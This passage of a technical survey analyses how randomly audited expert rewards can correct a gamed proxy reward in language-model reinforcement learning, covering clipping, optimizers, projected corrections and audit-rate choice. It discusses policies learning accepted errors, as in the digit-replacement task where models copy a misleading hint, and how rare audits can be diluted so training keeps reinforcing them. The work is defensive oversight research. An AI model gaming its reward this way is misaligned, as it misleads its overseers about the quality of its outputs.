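| Gradient, with a denominator from earlier steps applied before averaging | Unbiased for the full-audit update with the same denominators |

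The last option needs a sensible starting value for v, which can be estimated from a few batches processed without updating the model. It also removes Adam's damping, so a catch after a stretch without catches moves the parameter by the full 31 ordinary steps. A developer has to consider whether the model can tolerate a step that large.

### When one large step overshoots

Multiplying a gradient by 32 gives a different update from taking 32 steps, because the gradient changes after each step. In *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, Karampatziakis and Langford (2010) developed an alternative for linear models. They treat an example with weight h as h copies and compute the parameters that infinitely many tiny steps on those copies would produce.

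For a linear model with weights θ and prediction θ·x, every gradient for an example points along its feature vector x. The whole sequence of tiny steps therefore reduces to one step of −s(h)x. The function s starts at 0 and grows at the rate η ∂L/∂V, where η is the learning rate and the derivative is taken at the prediction reached so far. For the squared loss ½(V − y)², this gives

s(h) = (V − y)(1 − e^(−hη‖x‖²))/‖x‖².

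The new prediction is y + (V − y)e^(−hη‖x‖²), which approaches the target y but never passes it. If the prediction is 0, the target is 1 and η‖x‖² = 0.1, a single step with weight 32 moves the prediction to 3.2, while the closed form moves it to 0.96.

Karampatziakis and Langford proved that these updates are invariant to splitting, meaning that a step with weight a + b equals a step with weight a followed by one with weight b. They also found closed-form updates for the logistic, hinge and several other losses.

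They tested the method on four text-classification datasets with an active learner, which requests each label with probability P and gives it weight 1/P, as is done with audited samples. When they multiplied the gradient by the weight, active learning needed about twice as many labels as ordinary training to reach a given accuracy on two of the datasets. With the invariant updates, it needed fewer labels than ordinary training on all four, by factors of 1.8 to 7.6. The method also made the learning rate easier to choose. Even with all weights equal to 1, 31% of the learning-rate schedules they tried for squared loss came within 0.1 percentage points of the best accuracy, compared with 3% for standard gradient descent.

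But the invariant step is biased. In the squared-loss example, an audit with probability 1/32 moves the prediction by 0.96, or 0.03 when averaged over audited and unaudited samples, while an ordinary gradient step under full auditing would move it by 0.1. The bias arises because the step is a nonlinear function of the weight, even though the weighted loss is correct on average.

*Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates* (Chen and Orabona, 2023) helps explain why the method can still work. Chen and Orabona interpreted it as an approximation of an implicit update, which uses the gradient at the point where the step ends rather than where it begins. They proved a better bound than for plain gradient descent on regret, the learner's total loss minus that of a fixed alternative model. The result applies to convex losses and linear predictors, under a condition on the loss's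 derivatives that the squared and logistic losses satisfy.

Such a bound also applies when the learner trains only on audited examples with weight 1/p, provided it fixes its current model before each audit decision. The weighted losses then average to the full-audit losses, so low regret on the weighted losses implies low expected regret under full auditing, even though individual steps are biased. This argument doesn't extend to language models, whose losses are not convex in their parameters, or to the corrected proxy, which subtracts one loss from another.

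### Two actions and one audit

A policy with two actions shows how splitting affects rewards and penalties. Let z be the log-odds of the first action, so its probability is π = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The policy starts at z = 0, or π = 0.5. The learning rate is 0.5, and an audit gives the first action a reward of +1 or −1 with weight 32.

The derivative of log π with respect to z is 1 − π. One large step therefore changes z by 0.5 × 32 × 0.5 = 8 in either direction. With many small steps on a loss of minus the reward times log π, the derivative changes along the way:

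- For a reward, z grows at the rate 1 − π, which falls as π approaches 1. The end point solves z + e^z = 17, which gives z ≈ 2.66.
- For a penalty, z falls at the rate 1 − π, which rises toward 1 as π shrinks. The end point solves z + e^z = −15, which gives z ≈ −15.

Splitting the update into small steps therefore helps control the effect of a reward but makes the effect of a penalty worse. The loss for a penalty has no minimum where the steps could stop, because log π falls without limit as π approaches 0.

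PPO and GRPO use the ratio of the new probability to the old one instead of log π. This gives the same first step, but the ratio cannot fall below 0, so without clipping, small steps end at z ≈ ±3.24.

| | One large step | Small steps on log π | Small steps on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after a reward | 0.9997 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Probability after a penalty | 0.0003 | 0.0000003 | 0.04 |
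| Average change in z, reward | +0.25 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Average change in z, penalty | −0.25 | −0.47 | −0.10 |

The averages are calculated for an audit probability of 1/32, with no change to z when a sample isn't audited. If every sample were audited and given a weight of 1, z would change by 0.25 in either direction, and only the single large step matches this. Small steps on log π give rewards a third of their proper effect and penalties almost twice their proper effect.

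Splitting helps when the loss has a minimum or levels off, and when avoiding a destructive step is worth some bias. It suits value-network regression but not penalties on log π, and if the proxy never rejects a correct output, every nonzero audited correction is a penalty. A developer who needs the exact average can lower the learning rate, which shortens every step by the same proportion, or store the correction's gradient and add it in 32 equal parts over later steps. Under plain gradient descent, storing the gradient leaves the total unchanged, but the later parts update a policy that has changed since the gradient was computed.

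### A separate gradient for accepted errors

The projected audit correction that Moya and colleagues introduced in September 2026 treats the audits as a separate gradient. They assume that the proxy never rejects a correct response and audit only accepted ones. In the notation used here, their estimator is

ĥ = (1/n) Σ (mᵢ/p)(wᵢ − eᵢ)sᵢ,

where n counts all sampled responses, audited or not. Each caught error contributes its score vector times 1/p, and everything else contributes zero. On average, ĥ equals h, the gradient of the probability of an accepted error.

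Let g be the gradient of the probability that the proxy accepts a response, and h the gradient of the probability that it accepts an error. Accepted responses are either correct or errors, so g − h is the gradient of the probability of a correct response. Subtracting the estimate ĥ from the proxy gradient gives the corrected proxy's gradient. Subtracting λĥ instead gives an accepted error an average reward of 1 − λ.

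The projection changes this. Correct responses and errors share parameters, so pushing errors down can push correct responses down too. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of h that lies along g:

h⊥ = h − κg, with κ = (g·h)/(g·g).

The update direction becomes g − λh⊥. Since h⊥ is orthogonal to g, to first order the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance grows. Any probability it removes from errors goes to correct responses.

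This direction generally differs from the full-audit gradient, which is g − h = (1 − κ)g − h⊥. The two directions match only if λ = 1/(1 − κ), which requires κ to be below 1. When κ exceeds 1, training on the proxy makes correct responses rarer, and the full-audit gradient would partly reverse the proxy gradient. The projected correction does not do this for any value of λ.

The theorem describes training as continuous movement along exact gradients. It makes three assumptions:

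- The probabilities of correct responses and errors change smoothly and stay above zero.
- A fixed set of audited responses covers every accepted error the policy can produce during the interval.
- The projected gradient stays strong enough relative to the share of errors among accepted responses.

Under the first two, errors become rarer and correct responses more common whenever λ‖h⊥‖² exceeds h·g, the rate at which proxy training increases errors. The third adds a bound on the share of errors, in which the effect of the initial share decays exponentially and the remainder shrinks as λ grows. Random audits can replace full coverage in one respect. If every accepted response has a positive chance of being audited, ĥ gives the right correction on average at a fixed policy, though a single batch may still move the parameters in the wrong direction.

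### The language-model test

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit-replacement task, in which the proxy checks only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced an accepted error. They trained Qwen2-0.5B through a small set of added parameters (LoRA) for 20 rounds of 16 responses, with five seeds. Before this training, 30.5% of answers were correct and 39.1% were accepted errors.

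| Method | All accepted responses audited | Half audited | A quarter audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected correction, % correct | 97.2 | 93.9 | 95.2 |
| Same correction without projection, % correct | 98.4 | 97.2 | 96.1 |

GRPO without audits ended at 2.2%. With a quarter of samples audited, the projected correction used 72 audits per run instead of 293. The projection sped up learning but did not improve final results. Under full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

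These results show that a few audits can redirect training, but they don't test the factor 1/p. The code computes AdamW's step, then adds a correction that it rescales to the length of that step, or to a fixed minimum if the step is very short. Any factor shared by all audited responses cancels in the rescaling, so at a single audit rate the runs would have been the same without 1/p. The rescaling also makes a round with one caught error count as much as a round with six. Errors were also much easier to find than in the running example. At the start, auditing a quarter of accepted responses caught about 1.6 errors per round of 16 responses.

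Li and colleagues had less success on Countdown-Code, where they trained all three billion parameters of a model. The original rule collapsed the policy within one step. They don't give a cause, but the rescaling is a plausible one. AdamW moves most parameters by similar amounts, so the total step across billions of parameters is long. A correction of the same length along a raw gradient concentrates the change in the few parameters with large gradients.

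They therefore adapted the projection to AdamW's per-parameter scaling. If D is the diagonal matrix of those scales, a correction orthogonal to g in this sense is

−λD(h − ((g·Dh)/(g·Dg))g).

It still leaves acceptance unchanged to first order but spreads the movement across parameters as AdamW does. Li and colleagues applied the correction after the batch's optimizer updates and chose its size using a separate training state. They note that the original guarantees don't carry over.

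The adapted version no longer collapsed the policy, but accepted errors still rose from about 25% of responses to 64.8% in the last ten steps, and only 18.1% of responses were correct. Without the projection, accepted errors fell to 15.2%, and 26.5% of responses were correct. Each result comes from a single run. Li and colleagues point out that the proxy reward keeps reinforcing errors at every step, while the projected correction is orthogonal to that reward's gradient. If errors grow mainly along the direction that raises acceptance, the projection removes the part of the correction that would have opposed them.

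## Keeping clipping from discarding audited samples

Clipping can remove most of a rare large correction before it reaches Adam, which also weakens such corrections. In the running example, a caught error gets a correction of −32. If the code caps the size of corrections at 4, an audit has an eighth of its intended average effect, and an accepted error keeps an average reward of +0.875 instead of 0.

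Training code often clips the reward, PPO's probability ratio and the gradient norm. Turning off a clip only for audited samples can still leave a bias, because the code still clips the unaudited samples in the same average. It is usually safer to clip values before multiplying them by 1/p, while they are still of ordinary size.

No published experiment seems to exempt audited samples from any of these clips. Li and colleagues kept a ratio clip of 0.2 and a gradient clip of 1.0 in all their audited runs. The case for an exemption therefore rests on arithmetic and on experiments with ordinary rewards.

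### Clipping rewards before scaling them

For the reward, the exemption takes one line of code. The code limits the proxy reward and the expert reward separately, then computes the correction and leaves the result alone:

Rᵢ = clip(wᵢ) + (mᵢ/p)(clip(eᵢ) − clip(wᵢ)).

This averages to clip(eᵢ), the reward that auditing every sample with the same limits would give. With rewards of 0 and 1, the limits never take effect, so a caught error gets the full −31.

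Skipping the clip whenever an output was audited gives the same result only if the proxy rewards already lie within the limits. Suppose a reward model scores a bad output 8, the limits are −5 and 5, and the expert reward is 0. The output's reward is 5 without an audit and 8 − 32 × 8 = −248 with one. The average is −2.9 instead of 0.

Some code caps the weight 1/p instead of the reward. Nomand and colleagues give the resulting bias for their own inverse-probability weights. Their result implies that, for audits, a cap of c shrinks the average correction to cp times its proper size, which is again an eighth for a cap of 4 and an audit rate of 1/32. They also measured how capping the weights affects training, although their weights correct for which responses the code finishes, not which ones an expert checks. With the cap, average accuracy fell from 56.0% to 55.2% on mathematics and from 22.1%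 to 21.6% on programming, and the gradient's mean squared error rose from 0.145 to 0.152.

### When the ratio clip matters

PPO and GRPO compute a ratio r for each token, its current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the clip blocks a token's gradient when the advantage A is positive and r is above 1.2, or when A is negative and r is below 0.8. Otherwise, the token contributes rA times its score vector to the gradient.

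Every ratio is 1 on the first update after sampling, so exempting audited samples from clipping matters only if the code makes several updates per batch or trains on stale data. Li and colleagues made one update per step on LeetCode, so the ratio clip should have had no effect there. They made two per step on Countdown-Code, where only the second could trigger the clip.

Slow audits make stale data more likely if training continues while the experts work. Ratios can also differ from 1 for numerical reasons, if the code takes the old probabilities from the software that generated the responses. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on training a large reasoning model, describes a correlation of only about 0.9 between the probabilities computed during generation and those computed during training. Using higher precision in the output layer raised the correlation to about 0.99.

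### What an exemption restores

Suppose a later minibatch contains the group from the running example with one error among 8 accepted responses, and the code audits whole groups. As before, the error's centered advantage is +0.5 without an audit, −29.5 with one and −0.4375 under full auditing. The ratios depend on earlier minibatches but not on this minibatch's audits, so they stay fixed when we average over those audits. The table gives the average advantage applied to one of the error's tokens after clipping.

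| Token's ratio | Full audit with clipping | Clip applied to corrected advantages | Audited samples exempt | Clip first, then scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| Above 1.2 | −0.44 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.44 |
| Below 0.8 | 0 | +0.48 | −0.44 | 0 |

Clipping does the most harm when the ratio is below 0.8, because it blocks the rare −29.5 penalty from an audit but lets every +0.5 through. The average update then makes the error more likely. Exempting audited samples from clipping restores the penalty and gives the same average update as a full audit without clipping.

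Above 1.2, the exemption changes nothing because PPO does not clip negative advantages there. The clip blocks the unaudited samples' +0.5, which makes the average penalty twice as strong as it should be. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the same effect for noise that is +σ or −σ with equal probability. Above the upper limit, clipping moves the average from 0 to −σ/2. This kind of shift may explain the random-reward results mentioned earlier.

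The last column uses the construction that earlier protected the value network. Let L(r, A) be PPO's clipped loss, Aᵢ(w) and Aᵢ(e) the advantages from proxy and expert rewards, q the probability of auditing the group, and Z an indicator that is 1 if the audit takes place. The code computes

L(r, Aᵢ(w)) + (Z/q)(L(r, Aᵢ(e)) − L(r, Aᵢ(w))).

For fixed ratios, this averages to exactly the loss that a fully audited PPO or GRPO run would use, including its clipping. The same holds when advantages are normalized by the group standard deviation.

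None of these methods makes it safe to use the same audit twice, because after the first pass over a batch, the ratios depend on what the audits found. Suppose the first pass halves the probability of a caught error's tokens and barely changes an uncaught error's. On the second pass, a caught error that is exempt from clipping contributes −29.5 × 0.5 = −14.75 and an uncaught one contributes +0.5, for an average of +0.02. The average would be about −0.44 with a full audit and +0.48 with the ordinary clip, so the exemption recovers only half of the difference. To keep the guarantee, the code should use each audited output in only one update and draw audits separately for each minibatch.

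### What an exemption risks

The risks differ for positive and negative advantages. If a policy choosing between two tokens samples one that had a probability of 0.01, the gradient with respect to that token's log-odds is A × π(1 − π)/0.01, where A is the advantage and π is the token's current probability.

The advantage is large and positive when an audit approves an output that the proxy rejected, or when the code uses the verdict-only reward. Without the upper clipping limit, the gradient on the logit of a token that starts at probability 0.01 grows from 0.99A to 25A at π = 0.5, then shrinks. Exempting audited samples from the limit keeps the part of the expert's approval that clipping would discard, but one approved response can then dominate the policy within a few updates.

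Removing the lower limit adds little danger when the advantage is negative, because the ratio falls as π falls toward zero, and the push fades with it. A ratio that has risen is more dangerous. If other updates have raised the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 before the code applies the audit, an advantage of −29.5 produces a push of about −740. PPO clips only low ratios when the advantage is negative, so the ratio has no fixed upper limit and can become very high for a rare token. This is rarely a problem with ordinary advantages, but a factor of 32 can make it one, so exempt samples need a separate cap on the ratio.

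### One update per batch or wider limits

The simplest way to avoid ratio clipping is to update once per batch, on fresh responses. The average gradient is then exact, and the size of a step depends only on the corrected advantages. The developer gives up the extra updates each batch could have provided. In the running example, one update on 256 outputs would replace four updates on 64. Bai and colleagues switched off PPO's clip for their comparison because they used fresh data and one update per batch, which left the clip with no purpose.

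Wider clipping limits discard fewer audits, but the bias returns whenever a ratio crosses them. When an audit catches an error, the limit that needs widening is the lower one, and the common "clip-higher" setting raises only the upper one. There is some evidence that wide limits make training less stable. When Bai and colleagues widened GRPO's clip from 0.2 to 0.4, the gradient had larger spikes and training accuracy dropped temporarily.

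Lowering the learning rate also helps with this clip, since the ratios then move less between sampling and the last update.

### Clipping the weight and keeping the gradient

*MiniMax-M1* introduced CISPO, which caps the ratio but never blocks a token's gradient. Each token contributes

min(r, c) × A × its score vector,

where c is the cap and the code treats min(r, c) as a constant when it computes the gradient. The motivation had nothing to do with audits. The developers made 16 rounds of updates per batch and found that PPO's clip removed rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, after the first update. In a test on mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO, a GRPO variant with a raised upper limit, in half the training steps.

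CISPO suits random audits because its cap depends only on the ratio, whereas PPO's clip also depends on the advantage's sign, which an audit can flip. For fixed ratios and centered advantages, CISPO's average update over audits equals its update under full auditing. Capping the ratio slightly biases the gradient, as *MiniMax-M1* acknowledges, but it does so under full auditing too. The largest coefficient for a caught error in the example is 29.5c.

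*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a later version with an upper cap and a lower bound of zero. The zero bound lets the penalty for an audited error shrink as the response becomes less likely. With a lower bound of 0.8, for example, the penalty would keep most of its weight however unlikely the response had become.

CISPO may be unstable when the data are very stale. Bai and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters with a new batch for each update, but refreshed the policy that generated the responses only every 64 updates. CISPO's training accuracy fell sharply at 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and policy gradient with uncapped ratios collapsed at 8 and 32 billion. GRPO did not collapse, so the clip that discards audited samples also appears to protect against this instability.

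The paper's own method, Proximal KL, replaces the clip with a penalty on moving away from a recent copy of the policy. It also avoided collapse, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained with it reached 50% training accuracy after about 200 updates, compared with 640 for GRPO. In each of seven comparisons with off-policy data, Proximal KL had higher average accuracy than GRPO on eight mathematics benchmarks, by up to 2.58 points.

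The penalty is a separate term subtracted from the advantage, so audits also keep their correct average here when advantages are centered. But Bai and colleagues tuned it for ordinary advantages. With their recommended settings (a coefficient of 0.30 and a bound of 0.05 per token), the penalty on a 100-token response cannot exceed 1.5, which would have little effect against an advantage of −29.5.

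### Tapered off-policy REINFORCE

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) gives every response with a positive reward a weight of 1. It weights a response with a negative reward by its probability ratio, computed over the whole response and clipped to between 0 and 1. The policy can then relearn a good response that has become unlikely, while the penalty on a bad response fades as its probability falls.

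The paper proves that the fading is necessary. If the weight on negative responses has any lower limit above zero, the objective has no upper bound, because driving a bad response's probability toward zero keeps raising the objective. In the paper's experiments with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the tapered method kept improving, while REINFORCE without weights improved at first and then collapsed into mostly malformed answers. PPO made little progress because most responses soon left its clipping range.

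For audited samples, however, the average is biased, because the sign of the reward determines the weight and an audit can change the sign. If the method is applied to the centered advantages in the example, an uncaught error contributes +0.5 with a weight of 1, and a caught error contributes −29.5 multiplied by the response's ratio. Once that ratio drops below 0.53, the average becomes positive and training reinforces the error. In a 500-token response, the ratio drops that far if each token's probability falls by only about 0.13%.

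Computing the two tapered terms first and scaling their difference by 1/p would restore the average but undo the fading, because the difference subtracts the proxy's positive term, which has a weight of 1 even when the response is almost impossible. A caught error would then always get a coefficient between −15.5 and −29.5, the situation that Le Roux and colleagues proved to be unbounded. This may be tolerable with one update per audit, but with many updates it defeats the purpose of the method.

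### How often ratio clipping occurs

Published clipping rates vary widely with the algorithm and the number of updates per batch:

- Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, trained models on human preferences with PPO and found that the loss was clipped less than 5% of the time on average. Removing the clip did no harm and may have helped slightly.
- *DCPO* (2025) tracked the share of clipped tokens during training. Under GRPO it rose over time for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and fell for models of 7 and 14 billion. Under DAPO it rose for all of them.
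- *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, which clips whole responses. It clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still trained more efficiently.
- *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) measured an average of 9.5% of responses clipped in one GSPO run, with a range from 0% to 17.2%.

None of these clipping rates is specific to audited samples. The code probably clips audited samples more often when it reuses a batch. A caught error gets a push about 60 times as large as an uncaught one, so its tokens are among the first to cross a limit. GSPO clips whole responses, which is particularly wasteful for audits. If it clipped audited responses at its average rate of 9.5%, almost one in ten expert verdicts would have no effect on that update.

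The clip also affects important tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tokens that GRPO clipped most often in successful responses from a 4-billion-parameter model. They include words that organize an argument, such as "Wait", "Since" and "Instead", as well as common tokens such as "the" and "1".

### Clipping the length of the gradient

Gradient clipping applies to every update, including the first. It scales the whole gradient, so a caught error that triggers clipping also shrinks the contributions of every other output in the step.

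The table again shows the parameter that controls a single trick. Its gradient is +1 in steps without a catch and −31 in steps with one. The clipping threshold is 1, the learning rate is 1, and the optimizer is plain gradient descent. Positive steps move toward the trick.

| Procedure | Average step | Largest step | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the whole gradient at 1 | +0.94 | 1 | Biased |
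| Clip the proxy's gradient at 1, then add the correction | 0 | 31 | Exact while the proxy's gradient is below the threshold |
| Multiply both parts by the proxy's clipping factor | 0 | 31 | Exact for a full audit with the same factor |
| Raise the threshold to 8 | +0.72 | 8 | Biased until the threshold reaches 31 |
| Divide the learning rate by 10 | +0.09 | 0.1 | Biased |
| Carry the clipped remainder forward | 0 in the long run | 1 | Exact only over time |

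The largest steps assume one catch. Without a clip on the correction, two catches on the same parameter in one step would add −64.

### Clipping only the proxy's gradient

To exempt the audits from clipping, the code has to compute two gradients, one from the proxy rewards of all outputs and one from the audited corrections. If it clips only the first and adds the second unchanged, the average is right only as long as the first stays below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 in the example, the proxy's +1 shrinks to +0.5 while the corrections still average −1, so the trick's average reward is −0.5 instead of 0.

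Using the same factor for both parts avoids this:

1. Compute the gradient from the proxy rewards of the whole batch and measure its length.
2. If it exceeds the threshold, multiply it by the threshold divided by the length. Call this factor c. Otherwise c is 1.
3. Multiply the audited corrections by c, compute their gradient and add it.
4. Pass the sum to the optimizer without clipping again.

The audits cannot change c, so the average is c times the full-audit gradient. The code can accumulate both gradients in the same memory, and it needs to reprocess only the groups that contain audits.

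This leaves the correction without a limit. A developer who wants one can clip the gradient of each audited response's correction before multiplying by 32. Each catch then adds at most 32 times that limit, and the average matches a full audit that clips every correction the same way. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) gives convergence guarantees for clipping samples separately when gradients occasionally have extreme values. When a batch is too large to process at once, the paper recommends clipping each minibatch's gradient before adding it to the total, which takes less computation. That would be a mistake for audits, because the minibatch gradient would already include the factor of 32.

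### Raising the threshold or lowering the learning rate

A higher threshold reduces the bias and eventually removes it. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (2026) proves that clipping at a threshold λ causes a bias of at most 2σ²/λ when the noise has variance at most σ² and the true gradient is no longer than λ/2. Doubling the threshold halves this bound. Audit noise is also bounded at a given policy, so a threshold above the longest possible gradient leaves no bias.

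*Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) gives a weaker condition for noise that has such a maximum. If the clipping threshold is large enough relative to the noise, the average clipped gradient is biased but still points in a direction that reduces the loss. The required threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the audit rate p, so it is about eight times higher at a rate of 1/256 than at 1/32.

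A high threshold also removes a safeguard against other problems. Le Roux and colleagues found that ordinary importance sampling, which weights responses by their uncapped ratios, performed as well as their tapered method with a gradient clip of 1.0, even though its gradients grew larger during training. They then raised the threshold to 100 and used training data with 60% wrong answers. Under these conditions, ordinary importance sampling increased the model's share of bad answers from 12% to 31%. The tapered method also did worse than before, but it improved on the original model.

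Lowering the learning rate alone does not stop gradient clipping, because the code clips the gradient before multiplying it by the learning rate. In the table, the lower rate makes every step ten times shorter but leaves the ratio between the trick's reward and its penalty unchanged. It helps when combined with a higher threshold. Raising the threshold from 1 to 31 and dividing the learning rate by 31 removes the bias and, under plain gradient descent, keeps the longest possible step the same, but ordinary steps become 31 times shorter.

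### Carrying the remainder into later steps

Error feedback keeps what the clip removes. The code stores a remainder u, which starts at zero. At each step it adds u to the new gradient g, clips the sum to get the step v, and stores the rest:

v = clip(g + u), then u ← g + u − v.

Over many steps, the sum of all v equals the sum of all g minus the final remainder, so nothing is lost if the remainder stays bounded. In the example, a catch produces a step of −1 and leaves a remainder of −30. Each of the next 15 steps has a new gradient of +1, but the applied step is still −1 until the remainder is used up. The catch takes effect over 16 steps, each of length 1.

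This would also solve the problem with Adam in the example. Adam would receive only values of +1 and −1, so its running average of squared gradients would stay at 1 and it would not shrink the correction. However, the correction would be delayed, and if the average gradient is longer than the threshold, the remainder would grow without limit.

Differentially private training clips each example's gradient. In *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias*, Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2023) show that ordinary clipping can make training settle at the wrong point, where the clipped gradients cancel but the true ones do not. Their method, DiceSGD, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length of C₁, averages the results, and adds the remainder from earlier clipping, which is itself clipped to a maximum length of C₂. Before privacy noise is added, a step is therefore never longer than C₁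 + C₂.

If C₂ is at least C₁, the algorithm can rest at a point where the true gradient is zero. The convergence theorem requires the stronger condition C₂ ≥ 3C₁ + σ/B, where σ measures the gradient noise and B is the batch size. Rare audits increase σ, so they would require a larger C₂, which would allow longer steps.

With the same privacy guarantee and a clipping threshold of 1.0, DiceSGD raised accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 97.4%, compared with 99.0% for training without privacy. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 79.0% to 86.3%, compared with 92.0% without privacy. On a text-generation task with GPT-2, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference texts, rose from 56.8 to 62.6, compared with 70.4 without privacy.

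*Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (2025) makes a more cautious claim about a related method, saying that the variant that clips each example will probably leave some error unless the clipping level is high enough. These methods target the clipping of ordinary training examples, and their results come from supervised learning, where the data do not change with the model. In reinforcement learning, the policy may have stopped producing a trick, or switched to another, before the code has finished applying the stored correction.

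## Setting the audit rate and choosing what to audit

Raising the audit rate p shrinks the correction for each caught error, so clipping, normalization and Adam distort it less, but more audits cost more. If an audit costs 100 times as much as generating an output, the most economical rate in the running example is about 5%. A run that tolerates only small corrections may need a higher rate. A developer can also audit some outputs more often than others without biasing the average, as long as every output has some chance of being audited and the code records that chance before anyone sees the verdict.

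| Audit rate | Audits per step | Correction for a caught error | Audit noise per output | Steps that catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 32 | −8 | 0.36 | 82% |
| 1/20 | 12.8 | −20 | 0.96 | 49% |
| 1/32 | 8 | −32 | 1.57 | 34% |
| 1/256 | 1 | −256 | 12.9 | 5% |

### The cost-optimal rate

Let g be the cost of generating one output and computing its proxy reward, and let a be the cost of one audit. Let B be the average squared difference between the expert and proxy rewards, and let A = Var(e) − B, where Var(e) is the variance of the expert rewards.

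1. The corrected proxy has variance Var(e) + B(1 − p)/p, which equals A + B/p.
2. An output costs g + pa on average, so a budget M pays for M/(g + pa) outputs.
3. The variance of their average reward is (A + B/p)(g + pa)/M.
4. Multiplying out the brackets gives Ag + Ba + Aap + Bg/p. Only the last two terms depend on p, and their sum is smallest when they are equal.

The best rate is therefore

p* = √(Bg/(Aa)).

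*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for measuring a model's average rating with a cheap rater and an expensive one. The best audit rate doesn't depend on the budget, so a developer with more money should generate more outputs and audit the same share of them. If audits become four times as expensive, the best rate halves.

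In the running example, B is 13/256, or 0.051, and Var(e) is 0.247, so A is 0.197. With a = 100g, the formula gives an optimal audit rate of 5.1%. The rate doesn't need to be exact. For the same precision, a rate of 1/32 costs 3% more than the optimum, and a rate of 1/8 costs 12% more. Rates much further away are expensive, with auditing everything costing 3.4 times as much as the optimum and a rate of 1/256 costing 2.5 times as much.

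This derivation uses the variance of the reward as a simplification of the variance of the gradient. It also works for gradients if Var(e) is the variance of the full-audit gradient and B weights each squared difference by the squared distance between the output's score vector and its group's average. If accepted errors tend to be unusual outputs, B is larger and the best rate is higher than 5%.

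### When the proxy is poor or missing

The formula applies only while Bg is less than Aa. Otherwise, the best rate is 1. In the later batch with 20 correct outputs and 108 accepted errors, B is 0.42 and Var(e) is 0.07, so the developer should audit everything or trust the proxy less. With the best weight for that batch, λ = 0.16, B falls to 0.066 and the formula gives an audit rate of 33%. A developer who re-estimates B from earlier audits would therefore raise the rate as the policy learns to exploit the proxy.

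Without a proxy, the best guess is the average expert reward. B then equals Var(e), A is zero, and the formula sets p to 1. An unaudited output then provides no information about the expert reward, so the money spent generating it is wasted. The developer would learn more by generating fewer outputs and auditing them all.

Spot-checking without a proxy still makes sense if the outputs would be generated anyway, for example because a deployed system produces them for its users or because a training run needs a fixed batch size for other reasons. The best audit rate is then the highest that the audit budget allows.

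### Keeping corrections within the run's limits

If an hour of expert time costs 10,000 times as much as an output, the formula gives an audit rate of 0.5% and a correction of about −200 for each caught error. Few training runs could apply that correction in full, so the developer should work out the lowest audit rate the run can tolerate and use that rate if it is higher than p*.

- If the code limits rewards to the range from −5 to 5, a caught error's reward of 1 − 1/p stays inside when p is at least 1/6.
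- If the run tolerates steps eight times the usual length, the one-parameter trick from the previous sections requires a rate of at least 1/9. The developer should allow for several catches at once, because at this rate a sixth of steps catch three or more of the 13 errors.

Moving the audit rate from the optimum to 1/6 is fairly cheap. For the same precision, it adds 22% to the total cost when an audit costs 100 times as much as an output, and 58% when it costs 10,000 times as much. A developer who can afford only 8 audits per step can shrink the batch from 256 outputs to 64. This raises the audit rate from 1/32 to 1/8 and makes each correction a quarter of the size, but it also raises the variance of the average reward in a step by 32%.

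A low audit rate also gives a new trick time to spread. If the trick appears once per step, it has a 28% chance of going uncaught for 40 steps at an audit rate of 1/32, and an 82% chance at a rate of 0.5%. Until an audit catches it, the policy trains on the uncorrected proxy reward.

### Auditing suspicious outputs more often

Let uᵢ be the expected squared difference between the expert and proxy rewards for output i, given the information available before an audit, and let πᵢ be the output's audit probability. The total audit noise is Σ uᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ. For a fixed expected number of audits, this sum is smallest when πᵢ is proportional to √uᵢ. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved a version that also accounts for costs and caps the probability at 1, so that the evaluator always audits the most doubtful outputs. To reduce gradient noise instead, the code should multiply √uᵢ by the distance between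 the output's score vector and its group's average.

In the running example, the proxy never rejects a correct output, so all 8 audits can go to the 128 accepted outputs. This doubles their audit rate to 1/16 and cuts the audit noise from 1.57 to 0.76. Suppose a monitor flags 16 of the accepted outputs, and these contain 10 of the 13 errors.

| Audits among accepted outputs | Rate for the 16 flagged | Rate for the 112 others | Audit noise |
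|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0.76 |
| Proportional to the chance of an error | 1/2.6 | 1/61 | 0.76 |
| Proportional to its square root | 1/4.9 | 1/24 | 0.42 |

Auditing outputs in direct proportion to their probability of error produces exactly as much noise as auditing them all at the same rate, whatever those probabilities are. This is because the few errors among the unflagged outputs get very large corrections. Under the square-root rule, more than half of the audits go to unflagged outputs.

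The rule needs an estimate of uᵢ, which a developer won't have at the start of a run. A bad estimate adds noise but no bias, as long as the code divides by the audit probability it actually used.

### A floor under every probability

No scaling factor can correct the reward of an output that has no chance of being audited. Li and colleagues audit only accepted outputs, which is safe if the proxy never rejects a correct one. In the running example, a developer who isn't sure of that can audit one of the 128 rejected outputs and seven of the accepted ones at each step, which raises the audit noise only from 0.76 to 0.88.

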